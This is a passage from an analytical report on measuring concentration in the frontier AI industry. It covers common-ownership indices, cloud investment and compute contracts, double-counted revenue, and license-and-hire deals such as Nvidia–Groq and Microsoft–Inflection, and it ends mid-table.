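Suppose instead that OpenAI's managers weighted each large owner by its percentage of the stock. The calculation includes the Foundation (26%), Microsoft (27%), Amazon (6%) and Nvidia (3.6%). OpenAI would then value a dollar of Anthropic's profit at about six cents of its own, and the link would add about 35 points. Almost all of that increase would come from Amazon, because the other three own little or none of Anthropic.

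### The airline studies

The best-known test of whether shared investors weaken competition comes from airlines, where the same investment funds own large stakes in several carriers. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu) compared the modified HHI of individual US routes with ticket prices. It found that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners.

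A correlation between the index and prices could have other causes, so the study also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The deal increased shared ownership more on some routes than on others, for reasons unrelated to the routes. Prices rose more where shared ownership increased more.

Critics object that the modified HHI mixes ownership with market shares. An airline that cuts its costs will probably charge less and gain customers, which changes both its prices and the index even if no investor has bought a share. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the airline data in 2022 and concluded that the correlation between prices and the index came from the market shares, not from ownership or control. They also found that the results depended on assumptions about investors' control of airlines in bankruptcy.

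In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, O'Brien (2019), who helped develop the economic theory, makes a related complaint that the empirical work is only loosely based on it. The studies used a formula for the effects of a given ownership structure as a variable to explain prices, which the theory doesn't justify.

Evidence from other industries does not settle the dispute. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson estimated demand for breakfast cereals in the United States and tested which model of pricing best fitted the data. A model in which companies maximise their own profit fitted better than one in which they also care about their investors' other holdings. I find this method more convincing than a regression on the modified HHI, but it covers one industry, and cereal makers may behave differently from airlines.

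### Control weights that nobody can observe

An analyst can look up economic interests in filings, but not control weights. The slides for *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019) similarly describe the theory of partial ownership as well understood and the measurement of control as a weak point.

Researchers usually assume that control is proportional to voting shares, which can give strange results. Suppose Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic did carry votes. If a single investor held the other 86.6%, the index would rise by about 155 points. If millions of small investors held it instead, the index would rise by 3,812 points, the same as if Google had full control.

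The difference arises because the formula multiplies each owner's control weight by its economic interest and adds up the results. Millions of tiny holdings contribute almost nothing to that total, even when they make up most of the company. The formula therefore treats the one large investor as if it were the only owner. A large investor does have more influence when the other owners are small, but few people would say that 13.4% of the votes gives complete control.

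Very small stakes produce even worse results. Microsoft has 27% of OpenAI and bought 0.09% of Anthropic. If Microsoft controlled Anthropic with that 0.09%, the formula would add about 164,000 points to the concentration score, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. An analyst should therefore never assign full control to a small investor without evidence of control, such as a contract or a right to appoint directors.

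### Whether passive investors change conduct

Critics ask how shared ownership could affect prices when investment funds rarely tell an airline what to charge. One possible answer is that the funds don't push managers to compete. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz found in 2023 that executives' pay depended less on their company's performance when the company shared more of its owners with competitors. Managers with weaker incentives may work less hard to cut costs and win customers, even if nobody asks them to compete less.

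Legal scholars have also questioned whether small or diversified stakes are harmless. *Common Ownership and Minority Shareholding* argues that some minority holdings can influence competition without amounting to control as company law defines it. This supports examining each investor's actual rights instead of giving every stake below 50% a control weight of zero.

The argument about investment funds is weaker for frontier AI than for airlines. Large index funds own shares in both Alphabet and Meta, and will probably own shares in Anthropic too. But founders hold most of the votes at all three companies, so the funds have little power to remove managers and fewer ways to influence them, though they can still sell their shares or complain in public.

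Google's stake in Anthropic does not depend on this dispute in the same way, because Google makes its own decisions about Gemini. But it is unclear whether the people who set Gemini's prices think about Anthropic's profits at all. If their bonuses depend on Gemini's revenue, they may ignore the stake, and 67 points would be too high. Alphabet's senior managers, however, have too much money in the stake to overlook it. Lichtenberg puts its value at about $147 billion at the offering price.

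Salop and O'Brien's framework also includes the price pressure index, which suits this question better when the data exist. The index uses the share of lost customers who switch to the other company and the profit earned on each, as in the Gemini example at the start of this section. It doesn't require a market definition or shares of compute. Nobody outside the companies seems to have good data on how often customers switch from Gemini to Claude, so the modified HHI is easier to calculate.

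### What the US guidelines say

Besides influence over a company and access to its confidential information, the agencies also warn in Guideline 11 that a minority investor may compete less hard itself, because it gains when the other company does well. This can happen even if the investor has no influence over that company.

The modified HHI accounts for this softer competition and, if the control weights are right, the investor's influence, but not for access to confidential information. The agencies apply these concerns both to companies, such as Google, that own part of a competitor and to investors with stakes in several competing companies.

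Guideline 11 sets no percentage below which a stake is safe, and it doesn't use the modified HHI. The agencies' 100-point threshold applies to the rise in the ordinary HHI from a merger, so comparing Google's 67 points with it only gives a sense of scale. The 67 points don't show that the stake is safe, and 102 points would not create a presumption of harm.

US merger law also exempts stock bought solely for investment, if the buyer doesn't use it to reduce competition. A pension fund could rely on this exemption more easily than Google could, because Google competes with Anthropic and supplies it.

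Existing stakes also complicate the review of a later merger. Azar and Tzanaki note in *Common Ownership and Merger Control Enforcement* that shared ownership may change a merger's effects on welfare and its presumed profitability. If Google bought the rest of Anthropic, the ordinary HHI would rise by 1,004 points, but the modified HHI would rise by only 937 because it already includes 67 points for Google's existing stake.

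The agencies' concern about confidential information matters more for Anthropic than its investors' lack of votes suggests. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic says in its prospectus that selling Claude through cloud marketplaces gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". They get this information as resellers, so they would still get it if they sold all their shares.

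## Crediting compute and revenue in cloud partnerships

A cloud partnership can bind two companies more tightly than a minority stake, because the contract affects where a developer's models run, who sells them and who sees the sales figures. It also makes compute and revenue harder to measure, because one company owns the chips that run another's models, and both may record the same customer's payment as revenue.

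A typical partnership has these parts:

1. The cloud company invests in the developer and receives shares or a claim on its profits.
2. The developer commits to spend a minimum amount on the cloud company's computers.
3. The cloud company resells the developer's models and keeps part of each payment.
4. The developer may also pay the cloud company a share of its direct sales.
5. The contract gives the cloud company further rights, such as exclusivity, early notice of decisions or access to the developer's technology.

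### What the contracts contained in 2024

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the most detailed public account of these contracts. It is based on documents that the agency ordered five companies to provide, and it covers three partnerships up to September 2024. The financial figures in the table come from press reports and company announcements.

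| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, plus any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for arrangements in which a developer spends a cloud company's investment on that company's cloud services. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them. One of the companies listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that it risked little, because it could resell the computers or use them itself if the developer ran out of money.

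At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years. These arrangements give cloud companies influence, but none of the published terms let them appoint most of a developer's directors.

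Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time. At least one other restriction required parity between a developer's own service and its partner's cloud. The developer could not release a new model on its own service first, or offer a substantially better one there.

At least one cloud company also saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". A list of companies able to build frontier models might therefore include Microsoft even if it had released none of its own.

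To protect confidential information, FTC staff often didn't say which partnership had which term. The report shows what kinds of rights exist, but an analyst usually can't attribute a particular right to Amazon or Google.

Two FTC commissioners accepted much of the staff report's description of the partnerships but not its discussion of possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), joined by Andrew Ferguson, dissented from the section on access to computing and engineers, switching costs and sensitive information. She still thought the report left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI, and she suggested studying whether such contracts restrict speech. The staff wrote that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from companies outside the study.

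### How the terms have changed

Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their partnership. Microsoft (2026) announced the latest changes on 27 April 2026. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes some of the earlier terms.

| Term | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Some products only through Microsoft's cloud, Azure | Any cloud, though products normally launch on Azure first |
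| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

The percentage in the last row is 20%, according to TagTeam's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft's announcement mentions no exception for sales through other clouds, so Microsoft may earn money when a customer buys OpenAI's models from Amazon.

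The amendment affected where OpenAI could sell its products more than where it could rent computing power. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, as Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. When Amazon agreed in February to invest in OpenAI, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The deal also made AWS the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, according to index.vn's *openai and microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

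Anthropic's commitments have grown far beyond those in the FTC's report. It has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, a total of $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for capacity only as the suppliers deliver it, but must pay for delivered capacity even if it doesn't use it.

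These are totals over many years, so an analyst should not compare them with one year's revenue. Spread evenly over their terms of about seven and ten years, the Google and Amazon minimums come to about $27.5 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure.

Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies to reach customers. Their marketplaces brought in 32% of its revenue in 2024, 47% in 2025 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of Reuters reporting on a draft prospectus. Anthropic's reliance on marketplaces may have peaked, since the share fell even though the 2026 figure seems to include Microsoft and the 2025 figure covers only Amazon and Google.

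### Three rules for crediting rented compute

Analysts can credit rented chips to the company that owns them, to the company that uses them, or partly to each. The first two rules correspond to Epoch AI's owners and users series.

SpaceX shows why the choice matters. It develops the Grok models and owns the Colossus data centres, but according to Epoch AI it has begun renting capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Cape Fear Advisors report that, under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side can cancel. Jing, who worked on the FTC's study, gives a figure of $45 billion, which equals three years of payments at that rate. A later headline by 龙 puts the maximum at $84.5 billion.

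In this invented example, SpaceX owns 40 units of compute and Google owns 60. SpaceX rents 20 units to Anthropic and 5 to Google, while Google rents 25 to Anthropic. The third rule credits half of each rented unit to the owner and half to the user.

| Rule | SpaceX | Google | Anthropic | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit the owner | 40 | 60 | 0 | 5,200 |
| Credit the user | 15 | 40 | 45 | 3,850 |
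| Split equally | 27.5 | 50 | 22.5 | 3,763 |

Splitting compute equally gives a lower HHI than crediting it all to the owner or all to the user. Each company's share under the split is the average of its owner share and its user share. Averaging the shares before squaring them produces a lower score than averaging the two HHIs, which would give 4,525. An analyst who splits compute to avoid taking sides will therefore tend to make the industry look less concentrated.

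Each rule also hides something different:

- **Crediting the owner** hides developers that rent. Anthropic disappears from the example, although it uses more compute than anyone else.
- **Crediting the user** hides dependence. Anthropic has the largest share but could lose all of it if its two competitors stopped supplying it.
- **Splitting by contract** hides the judgement behind the split. It also credits companies with fractions of chips that may not match what either could use if the deal ended.

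Instead of an arbitrary equal split, an analyst could divide credit for compute between the developer and the chips' owner according to how long the contract guarantees the capacity. If chips last five years and a developer has a firm three-year lease, the developer gets 60% of the credit and the owner 40%. If either side can cancel at short notice, almost all the credit goes to the owner. Under this method, much of the compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX could count as SpaceX's, even while Anthropic is using it to run Claude.

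Crediting compute and revenue is difficult mainly because few contracts are public. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found eighteen relationships, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company separately. Both companies named each other in only four of them. Anthropic did not name Akamai in its prospectus, for example, even though it had committed about $11.6 billion to the company. The two largest cloud deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals.

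For now, an analyst can record the owner and the user of each block of compute separately, and also split credit between them based on their contract, but only where its length and cancellation terms are known.

### How one payment becomes several revenues

Anthropic and OpenAI apply the same accounting rule differently when partners resell their models. Under the rule, a company that controls a service and is responsible for delivering it is the principal and records the full price, while a company that only arranges the sale is an agent and records its fee. Anthropic considers itself the principal when a cloud company resells Claude, so it records the full price and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI records only its own share, which it considers the more accurate figure, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's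 revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon. Amazon keeps $16, roughly the average fee in 2025. Anthropic then spends $48 on Amazon's computers, in line with the 48% of revenue it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

| Method | Anthropic | Amazon | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
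| Anthropic records the full price | $100 | $64 | $164 |
| Anthropic records the price minus Amazon's fee | $84 | $64 | $148 |
| Subtract what Anthropic pays Amazon | $36 | $64 | $100 |

The customer spent $100, but the two companies' revenues add up to $164. Switching Anthropic to OpenAI's method would remove only the double-counted fee, because Amazon would still record the $48 for computing. To measure the industry's size, an analyst should subtract payments between companies on the list. What customers paid for each developer's models, including through resellers, is a better basis for comparing developers' market shares.

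The difference in booking has led to a dispute between the two developers. According to 龙, OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replied that it was following accounting standards. Axios put annualised revenue at over $65 billion for Anthropic and over $40 billion for OpenAI. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that deducting the cloud companies' cuts would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6% to 10%.

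That range fits 2025, when cloud fees of about $351 million were 7.7% of Anthropic's revenue, but it may be too low for 2026. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, or about 17% of Anthropic's revenue in that period. This would be over a third of its marketplace sales, compared with a 16% fee in 2025, so the figure may include other payments. If the figure is correct and the rate has held, subtracting these fees would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion to about $54 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI.

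OpenAI's revenue can also understate how much customers use its models. When Microsoft sells a product that runs on an OpenAI model, the customer pays Microsoft. Since April, Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of that revenue, so the sale may add nothing to OpenAI's revenue unless another payment replaced that share.

Microsoft received $24.1 billion, including its revenue share, from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, estimates that this was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Adding Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI's would therefore count a lot of money twice.

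### When investment returns as sales

Double counting can happen even if every dollar comes from a customer. Circular financing adds sales that the supplier funded itself. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on that company's cloud and $2 billion on staff. The developer's customers pay it another $3 billion, which it also spends on the same cloud.

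The cloud company reports $11 billion of AI sales, but only $3 billion came from people who wanted to use AI. An analyst who used those sales to measure customer demand would overstate it almost fourfold. The compute figures could still be correct, because the developer did use $11 billion worth of computing.

Outsiders usually can't see which dollars paid for what. An analyst can estimate a cautious minimum for customer demand by subtracting the supplier's whole investment from the developer's purchases. If a developer buys $11 billion of cloud services from a supplier that has invested $10 billion in it, customer demand accounts for between $1 billion and $11 billion of those purchases.

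Anthropic's accounts suggest it has become much less dependent on this kind of funding. In the first quarter of 2025, its compute and infrastructure costs were 251% of revenue, so customers' payments could cover at most 40% of them, and the rest had to come from investors, lenders or savings. By the second quarter of 2026, these costs had fallen to 48% of revenue, and Anthropic made an operating profit.

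The suppliers' investments have also become smaller relative to the commitments. In the FTC's table, Google had invested only slightly less in Anthropic than Anthropic had committed to spend with it. Including its purchase at the listing, Google has now invested about $33 billion, or 27% of what Anthropic owes it through 2033. Amazon has invested $18 billion, or 16% of Anthropic's commitment to it. Anthropic will have to pay for most of these commitments with money from customers or other investors, although Google and Amazon have promised to invest more if it meets certain targets.

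A contract with the chip company Broadcom is a clearer case of a supplier funding its own sales. Rijo reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt. Broadcom's rental income from these chips could therefore grow for some time before Anthropic pays any cash.

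Microsoft's investment in OpenAI can explain only part of what Microsoft receives from OpenAI. Microsoft had put $11.9 billion into OpenAI by June 2026, less than half of the $24.1 billion it received from OpenAI in the previous twelve months alone. But other investors' money can also reach Microsoft through OpenAI. If Amazon invests in OpenAI and OpenAI spends that money with Microsoft, Microsoft's sales rise without any new customer demand. Comparing each company's investment only with its own sales would miss this.

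### Lock-in or a division of labour

Critics argue that these partnerships make it hard for developers to leave their cloud provider. FTC staff identified contractual obstacles, such as spending commitments and exclusivity, and technical ones. A developer that has tuned its software for Amazon's chips, for instance, has to rework it for Google's. Jing argues that tying investment to cloud spending also shuts out smaller cloud companies, which may offer equally good computing but can't afford to invest billions in a developer. Applications built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models may then end up on the same large clouds as the developer.

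Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, defends cloud partnerships as an efficient division of labour, because large technology companies are good at raising money and running data centres while developers are good at building models. Partnerships may also make it easier to enter the market, since developers can rent computers instead of building their own. Barnett also notes that most developers work with several large companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to cut off a competitor.

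Barnett's evidence runs to the end of 2025, and later events mostly support the claim that developers can use several suppliers. Anthropic has signed for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five from Google and Broadcom, and additional capacity from SpaceX. Claude is available on the three largest clouds, according to an Anthropic announcement republished by the investor GIC, although AWS remains its main provider. Anthropic has also signed contracts with smaller suppliers such as Akamai, which weakens Jing's argument that such companies cannot compete. However, the Akamai commitment is about 4% as large as those to the three big cloud companies.

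A developer with several suppliers may still be unable to leave one of them. Suppose Anthropic has committed to pay Google $100 and another company offers the same capacity for $80. Switching would cost Anthropic $180, because it would still owe Google the $100. Anthropic's other contracts show that suppliers can compete for its additional spending, but they are weak evidence that suppliers can compete for spending it has already committed.

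OpenAI's renegotiation with Microsoft is better evidence, since it changed an existing relationship. It suggests that a successful developer can escape exclusivity, as Barnett would expect, but also that the restriction had hurt OpenAI. OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in an April memo that the partnership limited its access to business customers, and Jing notes that OpenAI had threatened antitrust action over its spending requirements. A smaller developer might lack the bargaining power to get the same result.

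Both sides of the argument can cite the SpaceX deal. SpaceX has added capacity to a market that was short of it, and Anthropic can cancel, which limits lock-in. But the same clause lets SpaceX, a competitor, cancel and withdraw the computers Anthropic rents. Jing adds that SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's research from how Anthropic uses the computers, or could compete less hard to protect the rental income.

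Barnett's argument is stronger for developers that already have partnerships than for those that don't. The most useful missing evidence would show whether developers without a large cloud investor pay more for the same chips or wait longer to get them. Records of developers moving large training runs between clouds, including the cost and delay of each move, would also help show whether developers can switch.

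## Counting licensing and hiring deals that leave the company standing

Unlike a cloud contract, a license-and-hire deal moves a developer's researchers to another company. The developer keeps its name, its owners and often its product, so there are still two companies to count, but it may no longer be able to develop frontier AI.

### How such a deal works

Nvidia's licensing and hiring deal with Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, is one of the best documented. The companies announced it on 24 December 2025.

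1. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, so Groq can still use it and license it to others.
2. Nvidia's money reached Groq's investors, although Nvidia did not buy the company. Most shareholders were to receive payments based on a $20 billion valuation, about 85% of it up front and the rest during 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).
3. The founder, Jonathan Ross, and the president, Sunny Madra, joined Nvidia. Axios reported that about 90% of the employees would follow.
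4. Groq carried on with far fewer people. Groq announced that Simon Edwards would become chief executive and that its cloud service would continue without interruption.

*Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion in August 2026. Groq's valuation three months before the deal was $6.9 billion.

The table combines company announcements with press reports. Most of the prices are reported figures that the companies have not confirmed.

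| Deal | Payment | What the buyer licensed | Who moved | What the company did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Inflection's models | Two co-founders and most staff | Sold AI tools to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | Agent technology, models and some data | The chief executive, other co-founders and much of the team | Continued with a smaller team and a new chief executive |
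| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Language-model technology | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Kept its chatbot app and relied more on other developers' models |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake | No licence, but Scale agreed to do more work for Meta | The founder and a few staff | Kept selling training data |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Some coding technology | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | Sold itself to Cognition |
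| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Chip technology | The founder, the president and about 90% of staff | Kept its cloud service |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | Software for building models | Job offers to 109 staff | Continued under its three founders |

The Groq and Scale rows don't affect a count of frontier developers, because neither company was one before its deal. Groq designs chips and Scale prepares training data.

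Ownership records can mislead, as the case of Windsurf, a coding startup, shows. Google hired Windsurf's leaders but "did not buy" the company, as Obhan and Chimni write in *The company is not the capability*. Three days later Cognition, which makes a coding agent, bought what was left. A search for Windsurf's parent would therefore find Cognition and miss Google.

Unlike in the earlier deals, Poolside's founders stayed, while Nvidia sought the people who had built the company's models. The 109 employees to whom Nvidia offered jobs had worked on Laguna, Poolside's open model, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*. Nvidia also invested $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which bought it about 7.7% of the company. That valuation excludes the licence fee, according to 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*,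 a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report.

By these valuations, what remained of Poolside was worth twice its licence fee, while what remained of Groq was worth less than a fifth of what Nvidia had paid. But Nvidia invested in both companies at these valuations, so neither figure is an independent estimate of what the company can still do.

### Why registers miss the change

A company can keep the same registered name, directors and large shareholders when it grants a licence and its engineers resign. Nvidia does not control Groq, so Groq should not appear in Nvidia's list of subsidiaries. A 7.7% stake in Poolside is far below the usual ownership cut-offs.

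The buyer's accounts can provide more detail. Nvidia's annual report listed the price of the Groq deal as $13.0 billion at closing and another $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of this as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets.

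US accounting rules let a company record goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia, by recording goodwill, treated the deal as the purchase of a business. Only about 15% of the price was for the technology. The rest can't all be credited to the staff, because goodwill includes the benefits the buyer expects from combining the two operations as well as the value of an experienced workforce, which the rules don't list separately.

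The $17 billion recorded in the accounts is less than the $20 billion reported in the press. Part of the gap may be pay for the people who moved, which accountants usually treat as wages. Nvidia still owed $3.96 billion under the heading "accrued purchase consideration" in late April 2026 and $986 million in late July. That drop fits the mid-year payment that Axios described.

An analyst can search for such deals by looking for goodwill that rises without a matching new subsidiary. A rise like this doesn't show that the buyer controls the remaining company, because in accounting, a team and its technology can count as a business without the legal entity. The method works only for large deals. The Inflection payment, for example, would be easy to overlook in Microsoft's accounts.

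Research datasets can also miss the change. The starting list for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* includes Inflection and Adept, which is appropriate for a dataset that begins in 2022. But anyone who used the list to count developers in 2026 would include two companies that lost most of their model-building teams in 2024. Such a count needs an end date for each company's time as a developer.

### Four rules, applied to Inflection

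Ownership doesn't show where the capacity went, so an analyst can follow the staff, the model line, the compute or the revenue instead. Before its deal, Inflection had about 70 employees and a chatbot called Pi, and had just released Inflection-2.5, a model it described as close to GPT-4.

| Rule | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the staff | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the team joined Microsoft | Microsoft |
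| Follow the model line | Inflection released version 3.0 in October 2024, then stopped competing to build next-generation models | Inflection, which then left the frontier |
| Follow the compute | Inflection had planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, but the public terms don't settle who used it afterwards | Unknown |
| Follow the revenue | Customers of Pi and the business products still dealt with Inflection | Inflection |

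The staff rule gives the earliest answer, but that answer depends on which staff are counted. At Poolside, following the founders would leave the capacity with Poolside, while following the people who built Laguna would credit Nvidia with those who accepted its offers. The people who built the model are the better guide to who can train the next one. Their names often appear on technical reports, so an analyst can check where they work a few months after the deal.

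The model line is the most direct evidence, but it becomes available late. Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, did not publicly give up on next-generation models until eight months after the deal. The line can also split. Microsoft started its own MAI series instead of continuing Inflection's, so neither company's later models are simply the successor to Inflection-2.5.

Public facts about a company's compute can settle the matter. Poolside's founders told shareholders that they had six weeks in late 2025 to raise $2 billion for a large chip cluster, missed the deadline and lost the cluster, according to *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026). Poolside's chance of training a frontier model had therefore shrunk months before Nvidia hired any of its staff.

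Revenue is the worst guide to who can build models, because customers may keep paying for an old product long after the researchers have gone. Counting the $650 million licence fee as sales would also make Inflection look like a large developer in the same year that it stopped trying to be one. The fee is a one-off payment for leaving much of the business to someone else, so it should not count towards market share.

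A workable rule for a list of frontier developers is to keep the company only if it still has most of the people who trained its latest base model and enough compute to train another. If it fails either condition, the analyst removes it as of the date of the deal and restores it if it later releases a new model near the frontier. Under this rule, Inflection leaves the list in March 2024, but it can stay in a study of chatbot prices for as long as it sells a chatbot.

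Removing Inflection from the list does not transfer its customers to Microsoft. Pi's users did not become Microsoft customers when Suleyman moved there, so counting their usage as Microsoft's would wrongly treat the two companies as merged.

### Measuring a partial move

The HHI can include a partial move if it is based on something that moves with the staff, such as each company's share of experienced model builders. Let the buyer's share be a%, the startup's s%, and the fraction of the startup's builders who move f. The HHI then rises by

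2fs × (a − (1 − f)s)

If everyone moves, f is 1 and the formula gives 2as, the same increase as a merger. In an invented example, the buyer has 20% of the builders and the startup has 5%. A merger would add 200 points, and a deal that moves 90% of the startup's builders would add about 176. The two deals raise this measure by similar amounts, even though they are very different in law.

The share of all employees who moved is a poor substitute for f. About 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees, or 23%, went to Google, and using that share as f would add only 37 points in the same example. But the group included both founders and much of the research team. If it included nine-tenths of the people who could train a new model, the correct increase would again be about 176 points.

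On the day it happens, the same deal adds nothing to concentration measured by revenue or usage. This is accurate for current sales but leaves out the loss of a possible future competitor.

### Fine-tuners, resellers and licence holders

Licensing can also make the industry look less concentrated than it is. If a company puts its own name on a model that someone else trained, a list based on product names will show an extra developer.

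In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to get it to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity published the model under its own name, so a count by publisher would credit Perplexity with a model that performed about as well as R1. But DeepSeek had trained the underlying base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, while Perplexity's additional training used about 40,000 prompts.

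The test is who trained the base model:

1. Find the base model, using the published description, the licence or the model files.
2. Find the organisation that ran its pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Credit the model to that organisation.
3. If another company continued the training on a large scale, compare the computing each used. Count the second company as a developer too if its part exceeds a cut-off chosen in advance, such as half of the total.
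4. If the seller won't disclose the base model, enter "unknown" and don't assume that the seller trained it.

R1 1776 belongs to DeepSeek under this test. A model with a similar design to another can still pass, since two companies can use the same published architecture and each train a model from scratch. A developer can also become a fine-tuner. Character.AI trained its own models before its deal with Google and later relied more on open models from other companies. It counts as a developer for the first period, but not for any later product built on another company's base model.

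Resellers and regional companies are easier to classify. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary signs contracts with European customers, but it is part of OpenAI and should not be counted as a separate developer. A local company licensed to sell a foreign developer's models may share no owner with that developer, so grouping by ownership would leave it separate. The base-model test excludes the local company because it has not trained a model.

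Under the same test, Microsoft's share of the 2023 generative AI market would count as OpenAI's, because Microsoft's products ran on GPT-4 models. A study of prices would still count the two companies separately.

### A way out for investors, or a way around review

Defenders of these deals say they rescue value from companies that could not have continued alone. Poolside, for example, had failed to raise the money for its cluster, and it plans to distribute Nvidia's $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. The engineers who accept Nvidia's offers will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, with much better access to chips. Investors who expect such exits may also be more willing to fund the next startup. An Nvidia spokesperson defended the Groq deal as an example of "the American system working as designed".

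Critics reply that a good outcome for investors doesn't explain why the buyer avoided an ordinary purchase. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that authorities can review and block a merger, while a licence and a round of hiring look like two routine business decisions. Warren and Blumenthal, two US senators, wrote to Nvidia in March 2026 that the Groq deal appeared designed to evade antitrust scrutiny, and the Justice Department is investigating whether it was. This may be hard to prove, because antitrust law generally depends on whether control has changed hands. Stanciuc notes that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control, even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before. Britain's competition authority, however, treated the Inflection deal as a merger before clearing it.

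How much such a deal adds to concentration depends largely on what would have happened without it. Poolside's loss of its computing cluster suggests that it was already dropping out of frontier development, although this account comes from founders explaining the sale to their own shareholders. It is harder to argue that Groq was already dropping out, because it had raised $750 million three months earlier and was competing with Nvidia in the market for running trained models.

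The non-exclusive licence is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Another company could license Groq's designs, but most of the engineers who know how to develop them now work for Nvidia. The payout doesn't rebuild the startup either. If Poolside distributes the whole $6 billion, Nvidia's $1 billion investment would cover only half of what Poolside needed for the cluster it lost.

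## Reporting a range instead of one figure

Even after checking every stake, contract and hiring deal, an analyst has to make choices that another analyst could reasonably reject. The analyst can show how much these choices matter by calculating the index under several stated rules with the same data, and can separately show how far errors in the data could move the result.

### One dataset, five rules

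The table uses Epoch's median estimates of the compute that the five leading US developers used in December 2025. These estimates give a baseline HHI of about 2,220. Every row totals 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Rule | What changes | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate legal entities | DeepMind's British company and Google's own researchers may count as two | 1,890 to 2,220 |
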